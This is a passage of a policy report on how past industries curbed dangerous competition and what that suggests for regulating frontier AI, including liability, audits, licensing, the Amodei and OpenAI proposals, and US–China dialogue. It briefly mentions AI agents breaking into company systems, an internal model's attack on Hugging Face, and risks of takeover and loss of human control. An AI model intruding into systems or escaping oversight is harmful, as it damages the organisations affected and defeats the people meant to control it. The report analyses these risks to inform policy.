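Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but there is no comparable record or precise model for an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason not to put 16.6% straight into a cost-benefit calculation, but less reason to ignore the experts' judgement that competition is among the more serious risks, since people can rank dangers sensibly without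 knowing their exact probabilities.

No published estimate appears to isolate catastrophes that nobody intends and in which no AI system opposes its overseers. The Delphi figure for competitive dynamics may include AI takeovers that experts feared a race would cause. It may also leave out a slow loss of human influence, which the study lists separately and which might take much longer than five years. The tournament's 3% covers extinction from AI whatever the cause, so it includes deliberate attacks and takeovers but excludes futures in which people survive without any power. Multiplying that 3% by a share from the 2021 survey would not give a reliable estimate, because the two studies asked different people about different outcomes.

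## What has restrained such pressures before, and could it restrain them in AI?

Societies have made dangerous industries safer without agreeing on the odds of a disaster. Companies in commercial aviation, nuclear power, ozone-damaging chemicals and leaded petrol all had good commercial reasons to carry on as they were. In each case, something eventually changed those incentives, though with leaded petrol it took about fifty years.

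### Airlines that learn from each other's mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

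Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise hide. Manufacturers cannot sell an airliner until a regulator has certified its design, so they can't win customers by skipping the tests.

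The industry had its own reasons to accept these rules. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, and in the 1920s American aviation companies asked for federal regulation because the public did not trust aeroplanes.

AI companies could use a similar reporting system. Four rivals relied on the same testing firm in 2026, and Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. But nobody can hide a plane crash, while a company may never notice that an AI agent has been inside its systems. Airliner designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash remains useful, whereas a developer might replace an AI model before investigators could explain what it had done.

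### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that one more accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts what followed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Within nine months the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO reveals the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives.

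Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives left. Across the industry, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not solely responsible for the decline.

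This is probably the closest of the four cases to frontier AI, which also has only a few companies and where an accident at one could lead to strict rules for the rest. But most American utilities had local monopolies at the time, so a utility could show its procedures to a visiting engineer from another state without losing a customer. AI companies, by contrast, have kept some trade secrets even from evaluators they invited in.

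### A treaty that made it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Every country eventually joined, and production has now nearly stopped worldwide.

The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. Countries that expected to gain less still had a reason to join, because members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this turned a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by staying out whatever the others do, into an assurance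 game, in which each does better by joining if enough others join. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 but costs it 2 in lost trade for every country that has joined. Staying out then leaves it 4 better off if three countries have joined, but 6 worse off if eight have. The treaty also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not risk making the cuts alone.

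Substitutes helped too, and the prospect of regulation encouraged research on them. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back this research around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again when regulation looked likely. Rules on AI might work the same way. If they barred a developer from releasing any model that people could not monitor, research on monitoring would become much more valuable to it.

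Trade penalties have a rough equivalent in AI, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a group of governments could deny them to countries that refused to join an agreement. The comparison is weaker on what countries would give up. A fridge with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but a government that gives up the most capable AI may believe it is giving up military security. Before agreeing to this, it would also have to believe the danger was real, and the evidence for an AI catastrophe is much more disputed than the evidence on CFCs was by the late 1980s.

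### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1923, American filling stations began selling petrol with added lead, which stopped engines from knocking. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned the fuel. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a general ban but asked for further research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades, and scientists it funded kept assuring the public that ordinary exposure was safe.

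The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters. Carmakers, who had gained from lead, now needed petrol without it. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

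Leaded petrol is a discouraging precedent for harms such as a gradual loss of human influence. No single tank made anyone noticeably ill, and the companies that profited controlled much of the research. The best data on how people defer to chatbots also come from a study that an AI company helped to run. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, however, the heads of several AI companies say publicly that their product could be catastrophic.

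### Making developers pay for the harm

Most policies proposed for AI would copy something from these cases. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage its system does even if the developer was careful. Under the more common rule of negligence, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has established what reasonable care is for a new kind of model.

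Strict liability works well for moderate harms but badly for the largest ones, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. It saves society an expected $10 billion, so a developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. But a developer worth only $100 billion is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it could not pay for the whole disaster. The precaution saves that developer an expected $1 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer does better to take the risk.

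The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would award extra damages in smaller accidents that suggest a risk of a disaster too large to compensate. If a fault causes 50 small accidents for every $100 billion disaster, adding $2 billion to the damages in each small case would make the developer pay for the disaster in advance. But a court would have to estimate that ratio for a disaster that has never happened.

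Compulsory insurance can make a company answerable for more than it owns. An insurer that inspects its customers and charges careful ones less gives them a reason to be careful every year, not just after an accident. But in the example, the developer would need to be answerable for at least $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself, which is far more coverage than insurers normally offer for one industrial accident.

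American nuclear operators solve part of this problem by sharing the cost of accidents. Each carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute, up to a total limit of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial interest in how the others run their plants. But Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost more than ten times that limit, and American law does not require operators to pay anything above it.

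### Finding out what developers are doing

An audit helps only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay the auditors from a central fund and have other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators and can decide what those evaluators see.

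Auditors in Gujarat could also compare each reading with a legal limit. On thezvi, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of AI risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for these reports that a determined company would find hard to game.

Incident reporting depends on making it more expensive to hide an incident than to admit it. If disclosure would lose a company $50 million in business, a $1 million fine for hiding the incident will not be enough to make it disclose, but a fine of $10 million a day could be. A company that hid an incident for 30 days would then risk a $300 million fine. Even with a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $60 million, which is more than disclosure would cost.

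Licensing is the strongest of these measures because a developer must show that a model is acceptable before going ahead. Liability and reporting rules change a company's incentives but leave the decision with the company. Licensing removes much of the reward for rushing, since a firm that skips safety work does not get permission any sooner. But a regulator can issue licences sensibly only if it knows what a safe model looks like, and a slow or overly cautious regulator could block useful products.

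Verified agreements between rivals address a different problem. In an assurance game, each firm will hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too, and inspection can provide that confidence. The law already provides a little of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the delay to the company's next model. But it also found that Anthropic's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, its author believes that something really was postponed.

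### What the law required in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status | Main duties | Does it go beyond disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Slightly |
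| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Slightly, if at all |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | A bill, still under revision | Publish reports, undergo audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, in an emergency |

The European law is the strictest of these. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning at Anthropic's recent rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $3 million in New York. But the European duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company, like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face.

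California can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework it published, which makes a voluntary promise binding. The threat of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law and keeps another as its own policy.

Illinois's SB 315 covers some of the same ground, since the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act listed it with the California and New York laws among those their original bill would override. The original 2025 version of another California proposal, SB 813, would instead have had state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered for inspection. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged companies to accept audits by reducing their liability, so its effect on safety would have depended on how demanding the inspectors were.

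Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would require annual audits of large companies and continuous outside assessment of roughly the five largest. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, even one used internally, for an initial 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Many of the harms this report covers would never meet that definition, because they accumulate from millions of small events.

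Congress has moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

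The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without going through Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the department and from Elon Musk's company xAI.

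The November elections may change this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It is still unclear what the new majority will do, and Lau and colleagues think the states may act first.

### Two proposals on one day

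On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei set out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
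3. Every frontier company would have to accept outside evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, much as large banks accept supervisors.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not say what those levels should be.

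The second and fifth principles amount to a licence, though Amodei does not give officials a standard for granting one. The fourth, a waiting period, is the most original. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and hopes it will give people time to study a model before the model helps design its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the company did so weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

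The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because research would continue with the previous model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research at the present speed, and the newest model makes research 50% faster. If the company used the newest model from the start, it would finish in 120 days. If it waited 60 days first, it would do 60 days' worth of work at the old speed and the remaining 120 days' worth in 80 days, finishing in 140 days, only 20 days later than without the wait.

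Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait for each new frontier model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei has written that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but these figures suggest that his waiting period would not delay ASI that long. The figures depend heavily on one model's assumptions, and they don't measure what people might learn by studying each system for two months. Still, they suggest that the blocking powers in the second and fifth principles matter more than the waiting period.

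Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

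OpenAI's new text gives the usual reason for shared rules, that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones, but it doesn't say who would enforce the rules. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and suggested tracking computing power and energy to find projects to inspect. Without inspections, a threshold works only if every company trusts the others to report their models honestly, and OpenAI complains in the new text that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

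Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would need only one threshold instead of many, but somebody would still have to decide when a model had crossed it.

### Are the leading companies writing rules to protect themselves?

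In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out new competitors. After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar charge. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had ignored the danger from officials with the power to stop a model.

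The charge does not fit Amodei's main proposals well. They exempt smaller companies, and a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would fall hardest on whichever company is in the lead. A start-up a year behind would not have to wait. The charge is stronger when a company is about to reach the frontier, because it would then have to meet requirements that its older rivals had helped to write.

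Capture could also take the form of a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, although Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what it publishes in its essays. The draft is better evidence than speculation about the company's motives, because lawmakers can compare it with the essay and hold Anthropic to the stricter of the two.

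Amodei also wants to keep the ordinary negligence rule, under which companies are liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, rather than adopt strict liability, which would cost Anthropic more. But he says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

Le Pogam's worry about officials applies to a government that can stop any model, since it could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk with time limits, a hearing and a requirement that the government prove its case, but it leaves the power with a political appointee.

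### Small developers and open models

Many compliance costs are roughly the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Applying rules only above a high threshold of training compute avoids most of this problem, since very few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent state laws, for instance on checking users' ages, burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is an argument for consistent rules, and has little to do with whether frontier developers should face strict ones.

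Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated as methods improve, because a developer can reach the same capability with less computing power and stay below the threshold. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but a company might not know it had crossed one until it had trained the model.

Open models are harder to regulate because their developers lose control of them on release. A regulator can order OpenAI to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Liability is weaker too, since the person who modified the model may be anonymous and have no money. The last practical time to test a model for safety is before publication. Open models also benefit outside researchers, who can study them closely, and customers, who depend less on a few large companies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that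 open models are only a few months behind, restricting the leading developers would gain little more than those few months.

### Can restraint hold without China?

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model applied only to American developers, it would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. That would be a serious loss to anyone who thinks the leading country will gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

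A modest slowdown is easier to defend. Mowshowitz argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He also doubts that China would advance AI much further if it caught up. Amodei would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. This would protect the American lead but could also make an agreement harder to reach, because China's government may see the controls as an attempt to win the race.

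In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections, but it also didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted, since neither gains by letting software start a nuclear war.

In September 2026, after Trump received Xi on a state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use it to explain that the break-in was an accident before anyone retaliated. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds or let them check what the other is building. An agreement to slow down would need both limits and checks, and the nuclear powers took decades to accept detailed inspections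 of weapons that were much easier to count.
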